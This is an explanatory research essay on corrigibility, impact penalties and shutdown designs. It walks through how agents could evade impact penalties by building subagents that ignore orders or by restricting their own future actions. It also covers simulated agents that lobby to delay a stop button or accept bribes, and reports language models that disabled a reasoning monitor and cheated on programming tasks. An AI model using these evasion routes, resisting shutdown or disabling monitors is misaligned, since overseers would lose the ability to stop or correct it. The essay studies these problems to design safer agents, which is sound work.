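An earlier post in the series, an *Appendix* on how a subagent could get powerful, has a more alarming example. A is in a long corridor lined with alcoves, some of which hold teleporters. A robot that touches a teleporter can jump anywhere from then on. Only a teleporting robot can reach the red button, and the auxiliary reward for pressing it is large, say 100. A starts two moves from a teleporter and would need one more to jump, so V = 100γ³ = 72.9. A step closer raises V to 81, for a penalty of 8.1, and a step further away lowers it to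 65.6, for a penalty of 7.3. The reward for pressing the blue button at the far end is only 1. Without SA, A therefore zigzags down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter, so the penalty keeps it from gaining the ability to teleport. But if A can build SA without moving closer or further away, it builds SA and stops. SA then walks into the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. According to Armstrong, this is worthwhile for A if walking to the blue button would take at least three turns longer than building SA.

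### The corridor A cannot use

Under the inaction baseline, A cannot evade the penalty by stopping to reset the comparison value. Nothing happens in the grid if A does nothing, so that value stays at 0.43. Armstrong starts by penalising only gains in power, so D = max(0, V − 0.43). A is therefore penalised on every square fewer than eight turns from the red button.

The short corridor to the blue button passes by the red one. At the nearest point, A would be one turn away from the red button, V would be 0.9 and the penalty for that turn would be 0.47. If each step brings A one square closer, the penalties up to that point, discounted like the reward, add up to about 0.99. A winding corridor stays far enough from the red button to avoid any penalty, and a one-way door just before the blue button stops A from going back. This route takes 28 turns, and A prefers it to the short corridor if ω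 is above roughly a third.

SA can take the short corridor in nine turns. Once SA is next to the red button, it could press the button on the next turn, but V measures what A could do, and A is still eight turns away. The table compares the three plans with ω = 1, assuming that A would also need nine turns for the short corridor and that building SA takes five.

| Plan | Turns until a robot presses blue | R0, discounted | Penalties, discounted | Total |
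|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the winding corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| A takes the short corridor | 9 | 0.39 | at least 0.99 | −0.60 or lower |
| A builds SA, which takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |

Building SA is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns. If the one-way door is removed, A also incurs a penalty near the end of the winding corridor, because it could then walk back towards the red button. SA can still make the trip without a penalty. Without the door, every plan in which A presses the blue button itself has a higher penalty than the plan that uses SA.

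The evasion works only if A has no control over SA. If SA obeyed orders, A could shout "go south!" when SA was next to the red button, and V would jump to 0.9. SA's abilities would then count as A's. A penalty intended to keep A weak therefore gives it a reason to build a subagent that takes no orders from it. An engineer with a stop button needs the opposite, because a subagent that ignores A will also ignore a stop order that A passes on. Armstrong would like to add SA's own power to the penalty, but this would require a general definition of a subagent, and he doubts that anyone can provide one.

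A must also fix SA's program early and make it hard to change. A nearly finished robot that A could still reprogram would give A power, and V might rise before A switched it on.

The penalty still limits SA in some cases. If the red button lay across the short corridor, any robot using the corridor would have to step on it. A could then collect R by waiting for SA to get there. V would rise from 0.48 to 1 as SA approached, and A would be penalised for the rise, so SA would have to go the long way round. But Armstrong shows that this limit depends on how the designers write R. If R gave a reward only when a robot stayed on the red button for an odd number of turns, SA could step on it, pause for one extra turn and carry on. A could not do the same, because V is computed on the assumption that A would take the reward if it could.

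The penalty was meant to stop the agent from gaining an ability, but it now penalises only the use of that ability. Armstrong compares the result to twenty billion questions, which also penalises what happens rather than what could happen. Turner disagreed in a comment, arguing that some sets of auxiliary rewards, such as rewards computed from the pixels of a camera image, would not behave like that. Armstrong's comparison may make the weakened penalty look stronger than it is. The billions of facts in twenty billion questions are meant to include some that any expansion would disturb, while a handful of auxiliary rewards might stay constant as SA became very powerful.

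### Lost power and gained power

A mathematical appendix to Armstrong's series, *Subagents and impact measures*, generalises the result. Let P(A) be the most by which A could raise some auxiliary score above the baseline, with SA responding as A programmed it to. Let P(A + SA) be the most by which the two could raise it if both were trying. The pair could always choose to act as A and its programmed SA would have acted, so

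P(A + SA) ≥ P(A)

This inequality protects the designers if the penalty grows as power falls. Suppose the penalty keeps A from falling more than 0.1 below the baseline, so P(A) is at least −0.1. Then P(A + SA) is also at least −0.1, so adding a subagent cannot make the pair weaker than the penalty permits. The inequality does not help if the penalty grows as power rises, because P(A) can stay at zero while P(A + SA) is 0.47, as when SA stands next to the red button and A is back at base. The penalty still limits the score the two actually obtain, because P(A) is a maximum over options that include their actual behaviour.

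Armstrong illustrates the protected case with a subagent that has no legs. A starts 15 turns from the red button, which makes V about 0.21, and can make SA mobile only by giving away its own legs. If SA is independent, V falls to zero and A is penalised for the loss. Sending SA to press the red button within 15 turns does not help, because the button gives its reward only once and V is zero afterwards. If SA obeys A, however, A can still order it to press the red button. V does not fall and A is not penalised, so this penalty favours obedient subagents.

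Koen Holtman expects something similar in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which describes penalties for losing abilities that people may want later, such as the ability to build electric cars. Holtman expects penalties that preserve flexibility to give an agent an incentive to build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect, at least where resources are limited and the future is uncertain. This counts in favour of penalising losses, but the parent has this control, not the engineer. If the subagents take orders only from the parent and somebody shuts the parent down first, nobody can order the subagents to stop.

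Armstrong's verdicts on the three penalties, given that the agent can build things, are as follows.

| Penalty | Can the agent build a subagent without paying? | Does this defeat the stepwise version? | Does it defeat the inaction version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

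The twenty billion questions measure does not stop an agent from building a subagent inside a sealed room, since the facts outside stay the same. Once the subagent affects those facts, though, the effects count exactly as if the agent had caused them. Relative reachability keeps its protection because it penalizes only losses of reachability. Attainable utility preservation loses the part meant to limit power. Armstrong remarked that the other way round would have been better for low impact.

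The words "probably" and "mostly" mark a gap in the argument. When the penalty covers losses as well as gains, the subagent SA has to leave the original agent A's prospects neither better nor worse. Armstrong compares this to a person whose penalty depends on the cash in their pocket, and who spends the cash but keeps a bank card. One auxiliary reward is easy to manage this way, but thousands might not be, and he has no proof that an agent could manage them all in a realistic setting. He argues that it is likely because he, a human, found ways to do it in the toy cases, and a capable agent would have many more actions available. The agent also does not need a penalty of zero, only a lower one than it would get from doing the job any other way.

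The agent does not need a subagent either. Armstrong's general point is that, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, "the agent can evade it by adding restrictions to its own future actions". If A could disable its own ability to turn while walking, it could go down the short corridor itself without V ever rising, because it could not step sideways onto the red button. A could also build SA around itself and sit inside, with SA programmed to obey A only in circumstances that will never arise, which would make SA more or less A with a weaker penalty.

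### Krakovna's reply

Victoria Krakovna replied in a comment on another post in the series, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. She saw no point in considering the stepwise baseline without rollouts, since that version fails to penalise any delayed effect, with or without subagents. With rollouts, she argued, A would escape the penalty only because of two features of Armstrong's first example. The auxiliary reward was given only if A itself pressed the red button, and SA never pressed it. If the reward were given when any robot pressed the button, and SA did press it, the simulated future would include the press and A would be penalised for creating SA. The designers could also choose auxiliary rewards that any subagent would trigger, such as a reward for being in any state other than the one before SA existed. If A does nothing and there is no SA, the world stays in that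 state, but SA would soon change it, so A would be penalised for creating SA.

Armstrong's later grid already covers half of this, since R gives a reward when any robot presses the red button. SA still avoids the button, and the loophole remains.

Armstrong replied that penalising the creation of SA is not enough, because that penalty has to be larger than the penalty for getting the job done without SA. If every ordinary way of moving the database incurs a penalty of 0.3 and building a subagent incurs 0.1, the agent builds the subagent. He thought it plausible that building SA would incur a smaller penalty than almost any safe and useful alternative, because A incurs no penalty after that and SA can control the auxiliary rewards more finely than A's ordinary actions could. He also argued that Krakovna's suggestion required a definition of a subagent. She replied that it required only a way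 to recognise the starting state, and she seems to be right about this.

Krakovna did accept that the agent might gain by switching. She gave the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. At each bend, the agent turns the wheel, and the rollout compares this with a future in which it does nothing and the car leaves the road. The difference is large, so the agent incurs a penalty at every bend for not crashing. An agent that builds a driver and then does nothing incurs the penalty only once. Krakovna called this a general fault of rollouts that needed fixing.

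Armstrong also thought rollouts achieve less than they appear to. Once A has created SA and stopped, rollouts amount to an inaction baseline that begins at SA's creation. As in the corridor, SA must then not press the red button, but it can learn to teleport.

Another evasion works if the rollout simulates A doing something slightly different from what A will really do. A programs SA to preserve A's prospects for as long as A follows the simulated behaviour, and to do as it pleases once A departs from it. The simulated futures then look harmless, but in the real world A departs from the simulated behaviour at once, which frees SA. The trick fails if the rollout simulates ∅ and A really does ∅, since SA cannot tell the two apart. Armstrong first claimed otherwise, then corrected the post after a commenter found the error. Designers should therefore use the same inactive behaviour in the comparison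 and the rollouts. A rollout gives a fair estimate of a nightly job's effects because the job cannot react to what the agent is doing, but it gives a fair estimate of a subagent's effects only if the subagent cannot recognise the simulated situation.

### Turner's reply

Turner welcomed the example. In a comment on the teleporter post, he described the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power as "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". In late February 2020, three days after Armstrong published his full account, Turner proposed a new version of his penalty.

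Its main change was to drop the separate auxiliary rewards and penalise the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. An agent seeks power because power helps with that goal, he argued, so an agent that pays for any increase in its ability to achieve it has no reason to seek power. It also cannot raise its prospects for the goal while hiding the increase, as A does with the red button, because the goal and the measure are now the same. Turner made three further changes. He stopped charging for reward that the agent collects immediately, stopped charging for losses, and divided the result by the cost of idling for a turn, so that the penalty would not fade as the agent became stronger:

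penalty = λ × max(prospects after the action − prospects after ∅, 0) ÷ (cost of one idle turn)

Here λ has the same role as ω. Turner tested the formula in a small grid with an off-switch. An agent with the older penalty disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, while one with the new penalty did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

He expected the new formula to rule out subagent tricks. To keep the penalty at zero, SA would have to prevent A from becoming better at its goal, and then A would have no reason to build it. Armstrong replied privately that A's penalty is still zero after SA exists, because A does ∅ and the two terms in the formula are equal, so SA doesn't have to do anything to keep it there. A can also avoid a penalty while building SA. Suppose building it takes ten turns. A programs SA so that, if it is ready after ten turns, it restrains A for one turn and then starts work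 on the goal. If A pauses once and SA is ready after eleven turns, SA starts work immediately. SA starts on turn twelve in both cases, so pausing and continuing give A the same prospects on every turn, and the difference in the formula is zero.

Turner published this objection alongside his proposal, credited a commenter called Ofer with noticing it first, and largely accepted Armstrong's diagnosis about self-imposed restrictions. He doubted that the objection was fatal, because critics had declared attainable utility preservation doomed several times and the problem had then turned out to be a design choice that could be changed. That is a reasonable ground for optimism about research in general, but Turner also acknowledged that this problem had survived every change he had just made.

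The new formula had a problem unrelated to subagents. Krakovna described an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. If it let one escape and caused a pandemic, it would face no penalty, because the pandemic would not make it any better at designing viruses. Yet it would be penalised for improving its skills by reading a biology textbook. Rohin Shah, another researcher, said he did not know what it would mean to optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Turner conceded that the critics had good arguments against these particular equations, though he still thought the underlying idea was sound. As it stands, the new formula gives up most of the protection against ordinary side effects and still leaves the subagent loophole open.

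### Has a trained agent ever used the loophole?

All of these results come from reasoning about what an ideal planner would do. Krakovna and colleagues ran agents that learned by trial and error in the sushi and vase worlds, but those worlds contain nothing an agent could build a second agent from. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. A single random auxiliary reward was enough for the penalised agents to avoid side effects, with a modest loss in task performance. The experiment supports attainable utility preservation as a way to prevent accidental side effects, but it did not test whether an agent would give its power to a second agent.

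In 2020, Turner suggested coding Armstrong's grid as a good project for someone new to the field, and Krakovna believed Armstrong was already working on it. No one seems to have published results with trained agents since. An experiment could show that learning agents rarely find the trick, since they must spend many turns building without reward and write a carefully conditional program. That would be weaker evidence about a language model that can already write such programs and start subagents with a single command.

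Later work has mostly moved away from penalties of this kind. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as grids, because they require observable states, and advanced agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe completely. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers on language-model agents have mostly studied side effects when evaluating finished agents. One such test replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, which reveals risky actions without causing damage. This kind of test has no penalty to evade, but if it scored only the parent's own actions, an agent could pass it while its subagents did the damage.

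*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* is closer to the original idea. It builds on attainable utility preservation but replaces the agent's estimated prospects with any scoring function the designers choose. It also adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. The guarantee can cover only what the score counts as a violation. The retailer's database agent might start a subagent in one harmless-looking step, and the score would include the subagent's later edits only if the designers had arranged for that.

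## Can an agent be designed to create only agents that also stop?

Soares and colleagues proved in 2015 that utility indifference gives an agent no reason to build machinery that stops. Several researchers have since published designs meant to fix this problem, some with proofs. In each design, the agent prefers stoppable creations only because its designers gave it a way to tell them apart from unstoppable ones. How useful each proof is depends largely on how well that method works.

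### Two assembly lines

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. Each turn, it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1, until people decide they no longer want petrol cars and press a button that changes a petrol car's value to −2. They press it at the end of turn six unless the agent interferes, which it can do by building only nine petrol cars in a turn and using the remaining time to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent predicts its world perfectly, so its behaviour reflects its incentives rather than prediction errors.

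Without any correction, the agent lobbies for the button to be pressed later. Holtman prevents this by adding a correction f much like the 2015 one, except that the agent calculates it on the turn when the button is pressed, from the rewards it could still collect under each goal.

Holtman then lets the agent pause production for a turn to build a second line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol cars. The agent can build a subagent that stops one turn after receiving its signal, or one that ignores signals. Both cost the same to build, unlike the 2015 machinery, where the stoppable kind cost slightly more.

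Holtman uses a discount factor of 0.9. His factories close after a fixed number of turns, but for simplicity the figures here assume that the factory runs forever. A steady income of 10 a turn is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100, and two petrol lines are worth 400. After the button is pressed, the main line switches to electric cars and is worth 100. A second line that does not stop loses 20 every turn, 200 in total, while a stoppable one loses 20 only once, as the signal travels to it.

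| | Non-stop line | Stoppable line |
|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, if nobody presses | 400 | 400 |
| Shutdown goal, after a press | 100 − 200 = −100 | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| Correction f | 500 | 320 |
| Value after a press, with all of f | 400 | 400 |
| Value after a press, with 90% of f | −100 + 450 = 350 | 80 + 288 = 368 |

With the full correction, the agent has no preference between the two lines. Holtman compares four types of agent.

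| Agent | Which line does it build? | Does it lobby for a later press? | When does it signal the stoppable line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Yes, heavily | Just before the press |
| Full correction | Either | No | After the press |
| Full correction and a penalty | Stoppable | No | After the press |
| 90% of the correction | Stoppable | A little | After the press |

The uncorrected agent handles the second line best because it foresees the button press and signals early, so the line builds no unwanted cars. The corrected agents plan as though nobody will press the button, and the line builds ten unwanted petrol cars.

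An agent with 90% of the correction keeps a small stake in what happens after a press. Armstrong and O'Rourke had suggested this kind of change for a different reason. The stake is enough to make the stoppable line worth 18 more, but the agent now loses 400 − 368 = 32 from a press. Delaying the press by a turn gains it almost 3, while a turn of lobbying means one fewer petrol car, a loss of 2. In Holtman's simulation, the agent lobbies for two turns and the press comes two turns late. A larger stake would make it more careful about its subagents but also more eager to lobby.

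The penalty avoids this trade-off. It subtracts 10,000 from the agent's normal goal for every turn in which an agent with only the shutdown goal, in the same situation, could not collect at least 5. Holtman devised it to fix a different fault. In one simulation, something will disable the electric line on turn ten unless the agent gives up a car on turn three. The corrected agent keeps the car, so its factory is idle after the button is pressed. The penalty gives the agent a reason to keep the electric line working and to avoid the non-stop line, which would leave the shutdown goal at −100. The correction does not cancel the penalty, because it only brings the agent up to the value of its normal goal, which the penalty has already lowered. Lobbying cannot reduce the penalty either, since it is the same no matter when the button is pressed.

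However, the penalty depends on a total, not on whether the subagent can stop. Suppose a non-stop line built four petrol cars a turn. It would lose 80 in all and leave the shutdown goal at 20, so the agent could build it without a penalty. Holtman gives a more general example, a subagent that builds only petrol engines. Only finished cars count toward the shutdown goal, so none of his four agents has any reason to make the engine line stoppable.

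Holtman considers several remedies. Society could make sure that components with a stop function are always cheaper than those without one. The shutdown goal could penalise any unstoppable subagent that the agent originally created, although this needs definitions of "created" and "stopped" with few loopholes. He also imagines a hobby club, paid for by the agent, whose members enjoy building engines for the agent's cars. The agent would probably end the subsidy after its stop button is pressed, but it is unclear whether it should disband the club, or stop the members if they carried on with their own money. Holtman thinks property rights might be a starting point for drawing these boundaries.

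He relies on the same expectation as with flexibility penalties, that an advanced agent will want subagents it can stop and redirect. He claims the design meets all five of the 2015 requirements, but his case for the fourth depends on that expectation. Even if the assumption holds, the agent, not the engineer, would control the subagents.

### Successors and bribes

The correction protects better against a bad successor than against a bad subagent. According to Holtman, the 2015 result came partly from using a model in which nothing could change the agent's goal. His model stores the goal inside the simulated world, so the agent could replace itself with an agent that has a different one. If the replacement has a faulty shutdown goal, the correction is still calculated for an agent with the right shutdown goal in the same situation. It therefore doesn't compensate the original agent for the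 losses the faulty one would cause, which gives the original agent a reason not to create it. But a subagent is part of the situation, so the correction does compensate the agent for any harm the subagent would do.

In the simulations, the agent avoided successors whose goals would lead them to act differently, but it could still be bribed. In one run, a creature that Holtman calls the Bribal Cat offered free petrol cars if the agent would replace itself with a successor that lacked the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and the successor then lobbied. With an extra penalty of 10,000 for any change of goal, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

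Holtman's proof assumes that the agent always has a best action that leaves its goal intact, and the Cat's offer violates this assumption. The proof also assumes that nothing in the world reacts to which goal the agent has stored, although a more complex version of the correction does not need this assumption. The model treats subagents, people and falling apples all as physical processes, so agents created by a subagent count the same way the subagent does, through their effect on the number of cars.

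### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to rewrite any goal. The method first lets the agent refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. The new goal then rewards each action with what the agent would have earned under the original goal if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent gets this reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal.

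In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target on a grid. On the way it crosses a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables such requests. Suppose the target is worth 100, the detour to the button reduces the reward by 5, the tile sends a request half the time, and the bonus for accepting is 1.

| Plan | Original goal | Rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
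| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 50 | 101 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 95 | 95 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 95 | 96 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if asked. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no value on the agent's goal itself. Hudson also proves that, until the first shutdown request, the agent does as well as it would have with the original goal, assuming the world responds to its actions and not to its goal.

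The rewritten goal removes the motive to prevent shutdown, but the agent may still have other reasons to do something that prevents it. If pressing the button also brought in 6 units for some unrelated reason, the detour would be worth 102 and the agent would take it. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block its shutdown as a side effect, and advises ensuring that disrupting the shutdown channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. Carey's detour game failed in the same way, over a trivial gain.

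The basic version does not help with subagents, for the same reason. An agent with the rewritten goal values both kinds of machinery in the 2015 example as if no shutdown would take effect, so it still builds the unstoppable kind.

Hudson's recursive version makes two changes. The agent can now also refuse shutdowns and changes of goal on behalf of every agent descended from it. Its rewards therefore assume that nobody will stop its subagents either, and a subagent is worth no less to it for being stoppable. The second change is a penalty on any action that creates an agent whose goal is not recursively corrigible. The penalty is larger than the gap between the best and worst actions available, so no gain can make up for it. Suppose the agent's options are worth between 0 and 100 and the penalty is 101:

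| Plan | Original goal | With the penalty | With the bonus for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build unstoppable machinery | 100 | −1 | 0 |
| Build stoppable machinery | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Build nothing | 40 | 40 | 41 |

Hudson's Theorem 3.6 states that the new goal is recursively corrigible and that, until the first request, it performs as well as the penalised goal. Because the comparison is with the penalised goal, the unit lost on the halting software does not count against the new goal. Hudson's agent gives up as much of its normal goal as necessary to keep everything stoppable, a choice that Soares and colleagues had left open. If the stoppable machinery were worth only 5 and building nothing were worth 0, the agent would still build the stoppable kind.

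The theorem assumes a known set of actions that create unsafe agents, so the agent does not have to keep checking that everything can stop. Every action outside this set creates only recursively corrigible agents, which by definition create only agents of the same kind. The whole chain of descendants is therefore safe if the set is right, but Hudson leaves open which actions belong in it. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests including any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The retailer's database agent starts its subagents with a command and trains nothing, so the set would not include the commands that start subagents that ignore the engineer's button.

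The ability to refuse shutdown is also a risk. For the rewards to work as intended, the agent must be able to block the shutdown of its whole family of agents, and only the bonus gives it a reason not to. An agent that learned the bonus badly could block every stop order.

### Ranked goals

Carey and Everitt discuss a variant called causal indifference, which removes an agent's motive to influence the stop instruction and does discourage unstoppable subagents. But it gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed, so the human may not know when to stop it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes truthfulness one of five separate goals, in this order of priority:

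1. Wait for a human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid irreversible effects, as measured by a version of attainable utility preservation.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi separates the goals because of a proof that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent gets no reward after shutdown, gets a small reward for some catastrophes, and can take one action that replaces its reward with a large constant. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. In Holtman's factory, for instance, the agent still gets rewards after the button is pressed.

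The agent adds the five scores together, but the weights are far enough apart that gains on lower goals cannot outweigh a loss on a higher one. Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10, and an irreversible step lowers the fourth score by at least half a point. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which loses 146. The agent cannot gain anything on the off-switch goal, because waiting already leaves the switch as it was. The most it could gain elsewhere is 84 on truthfulness, 41 on impact and 20 on the task, a total of 145, so it waits.

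Nayebi proves that the agent will wait whenever it can, so a person has to approve every action. If a coding agent created more than a hundred subagents for one task, as Claude Code has done, someone would have to approve each subagent and every action it took.

The design covers subagents through a special command, "spawn", that starts a new agent. Nayebi defines an agent as corrigible over many rounds only if every agent it spawns is corrigible in all later rounds, which extends the requirement to every generation. Nayebi therefore defines the command so that each new agent inherits the five goals and passes them on in the same way. This builds recursive corrigibility into the command, so it doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. However, the guarantee covers only agents created with "spawn". A database agent that can write and schedule a script could start another agent without it.

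The fourth goal may not cover that case either. In Nayebi's 2026 workshop version of the paper, that goal uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which Armstrong's robot could evade.

Another theorem, for agents that have learned the five goals imperfectly, bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step at any point in a task of many rounds. The bound covers only one agent's own moves. If 20 subagents each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed could be as high as 20%.

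The theorem also requires each safety margin, the amount by which a safety goal outweighs whatever competes with it, to exceed 2γ ÷ (1 − γ) times the total weight, where γ is the discount factor. This is harder to meet than it looks, because the smallest margin is always less than the weight of the impact goal, which is less than a quarter of the total. So 2γ ÷ (1 − γ) must be below 1/4 and γ below 1/9, which means the agent has to care less than a ninth as much about each round as about the one before. The bound then grows more than ninefold with every extra round, and over ten rounds it multiplies the agent's errors by more than 400 million. Moving a database takes far more than ten steps, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a job like that unless the agent has learned its goals almost perfectly.

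### What checking can settle

Inheritance fails if somebody tampers with an agent and overwrites its goals. An engineer might then want to check whether the altered agent, or anything it spawns, will ever break the rules. Nayebi proves that no program can answer this correctly for every agent, because a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. For any program, we could build an agent that runs it and disables the off-switch if the program finishes. We could then use the checker to determine whether the program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

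An engineer can still prove that a particular agent is safe, or refuse to run any agent she cannot check. Nayebi instead limits the check to a fixed number of steps. A computer can then answer the question in a reasonable time using random sampling. The check can also be set up to reveal only whether the agent is safe, without exposing the model's weights or its users' data.

Checks on subagents can still miss violations in two ways. An agent that starts its first subagent on step 1,001 will pass a check of the first 1,000 steps, and a check that relies on sampled runs can miss a violation that happens in only one run in a billion.

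### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to drop the ranking. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, their principals, to guide, correct and control the models. Harms (2024), in *2. Corrigibility Intuition*, describes such an agent as one that sees itself as a flawed tool and focuses on helping its principal fix its flaws. He concedes that this definition is vague.

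*0. CAST*, the overview of the same series of posts, argues against training corrigibility as one desirable property among many. The database example suggests why. An agent that values both the migration and the engineer's control has to trade one off against the other, so it may skip linking its subagents to her stop button to save a minute. If it values only her control, the migration matters only because she asked for it. A subagent she cannot stop reduces her control, so the agent has a reason to make every subagent stoppable, including any that its subagents create.

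This argument is informal, and no theorem supports it. It depends on the agent having learned the right idea of control. If training taught the agent that the engineer is in control whenever it follows her instructions itself, it might create subagents that take orders only from the agent, and see nothing wrong. An agent attached to a slightly wrong idea of her control could also be hard to retrain, since it would judge each correction by that idea.

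### Do deferential agents stay deferential in a group?

All of these designs aim to make each agent corrigible. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether a group of such agents is also corrigible. They build on the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), in which an agent that is unsure whether people would like an action can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or reject the action. Waiting is attractive because the human blocks bad actions.

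The human in this model sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them more often when the parameter β is larger. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value has mean μ and variance σ². Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits for the human when μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and outside that range it is confident enough to decide for itself.

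If the value of agents' combined actions is the sum of their separate values, agents that wait for approval when alone also wait in a group of any size. Otherwise, they may act without approval. For example, an agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 waits when alone. But if acting together with another agent brings an extra 0.15 and it expects that agent to act, its action is worth 0.55 and it acts without approval.

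The opposite kind of interaction can have the same effect. Suppose the joint result is a weighted average, 0.4 of one agent's value plus 0.6 of the other's. If the first agent expects 0.3 from its own action and −0.2 from the other's, it would wait if it were alone. But if the other agent is going to act, acting too would dilute the bad result. The first agent's contribution averages 0.2, above the limit of 0.16 that now applies, so it acts.

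Agrawal and colleagues also describe two countries whose AI systems respond to the same cyber threat. If one system is off, the other gets a payoff of 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. If both wait, each gets 6. If both act, each gets 3, but if only one acts, the one that waits gets 2. A system that expects the other to act will therefore act too.

The subagents in the retailer's migration are more like the non-additive case. A finished copy of the database is of little use until the website reads from it, and a rewritten website fails without the copy, so finishing both is worth more than the combined value of finishing each alone. Each subagent might pass a test on its own and still go ahead without approval when it expects the others to do so. But the model covers agents that move at the same time, hold fixed beliefs and cannot talk to one another. A parent that gives its subagents orders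 could make the problem better or worse. The model also concerns whether agents wait for approval, and an agent that doesn't wait might still obey a later order to stop.

### What has been tried on trained systems

The designs differ mainly in what the designers have to get right beforehand.

| Design | What the designers must supply | What covers agents created by subagents? | Tests on trained systems |
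|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman, correction and penalty | A shutdown goal that measures all the harm a subagent could do | The same measure | None; he simulated a perfect planner |
| Hudson, recursive version | A complete set of actions that create unsafe agents | The definition of the set | Basic version only |
| Nayebi, ranked goals | A spawn command that copies the goals, and no other way to create agents | The copying | None |
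| Harms, a single goal | Training that instils the right idea of human control | The goal itself, without a proof | None by October 2025 |

Nayebi says that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms for a podcast in October 2025, no benchmark or training run had tested Harms's proposal, and he was looking for collaborators.

Only Hudson has trained agents, using small neural networks with 64 random starting points in a grid like the one with the button. The tile sent a shutdown request 90% of the time. Networks with the rewritten goal accepted a shutdown in 89% of runs in one layout and 92% in another, so they accepted nearly every request. Networks trained in four other ways, including one that received a large reward for shutting down, accepted a shutdown in fewer than 10% of runs.

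Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on programming tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found they meant to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the rewritten goal, this fell to 1%, though they still cheated in about 92% of attempts. Hudson changed only the instructions, so the result shows that these models can follow such a goal when it is in the prompt, but not that training would instil it.

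None of the systems in these experiments could create another agent. The language-model test would be easy to extend by letting the model hand the task to a subagent that the monitor cannot shut down.

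## Does an agent that does not mind stopping, or wants to stop, still leave agents behind?

Hudson's and Nayebi's designs each have a rule about creating subagents. Two other proposals focus on an agent's attitude to its own stopping. Elliott Thornley, who works on decision theory, wants to train agents that do not mind when they stop. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest building AI systems whose only desire is to stop. Either kind of agent might stop without resisting when told to, but its subagents might not, and both proposals discuss subagents only briefly.

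### Lives of the same length

Thornley uses "trajectory" to mean a possible life of an agent, up to the moment it receives a shutdown signal. He wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he shortens to POST. A POST agent therefore has no preference between lives that end at different steps.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always picks that option, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. A POST agent that could work for two hours and move 10 records, or work for five hours and move 100, picks at random. It would still do so if it could move 1,000 records in the five hours. Utility indifference, by contrast, depends on an exact balance that any such change would upset.

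An agent rarely chooses exactly when it stops, but its actions make some stopping times more likely and others less likely. Thornley argues that a competent agent never rules out any stopping time completely, so it always chooses between gambles over the same set of stopping times. He also assumes that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. In his example, an ice cream shop picks each customer's flavour by spinning a wheel, and a customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the staff to bias the wheel.

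He derives a condition called Neutrality from these premises. It applies to two actions that leave the same stopping times possible. If one action is at least as good as the other for every stopping time, and better for at least one, the agent always takes it, regardless of the odds of each stopping time.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests this by putting questions to language models. For example, a model that has to summarise a legal case can either just do the work or first write a script that makes a late shutdown more likely, which leaves less time for the summary.

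| | Chance of stopping at step 60,000 | Score if it does | Chance of stopping at step 110,000 | Score if it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just do the work | 65% | 3 | 35% | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script first | 25% | 1 | 75% | 7 | 5.5 |

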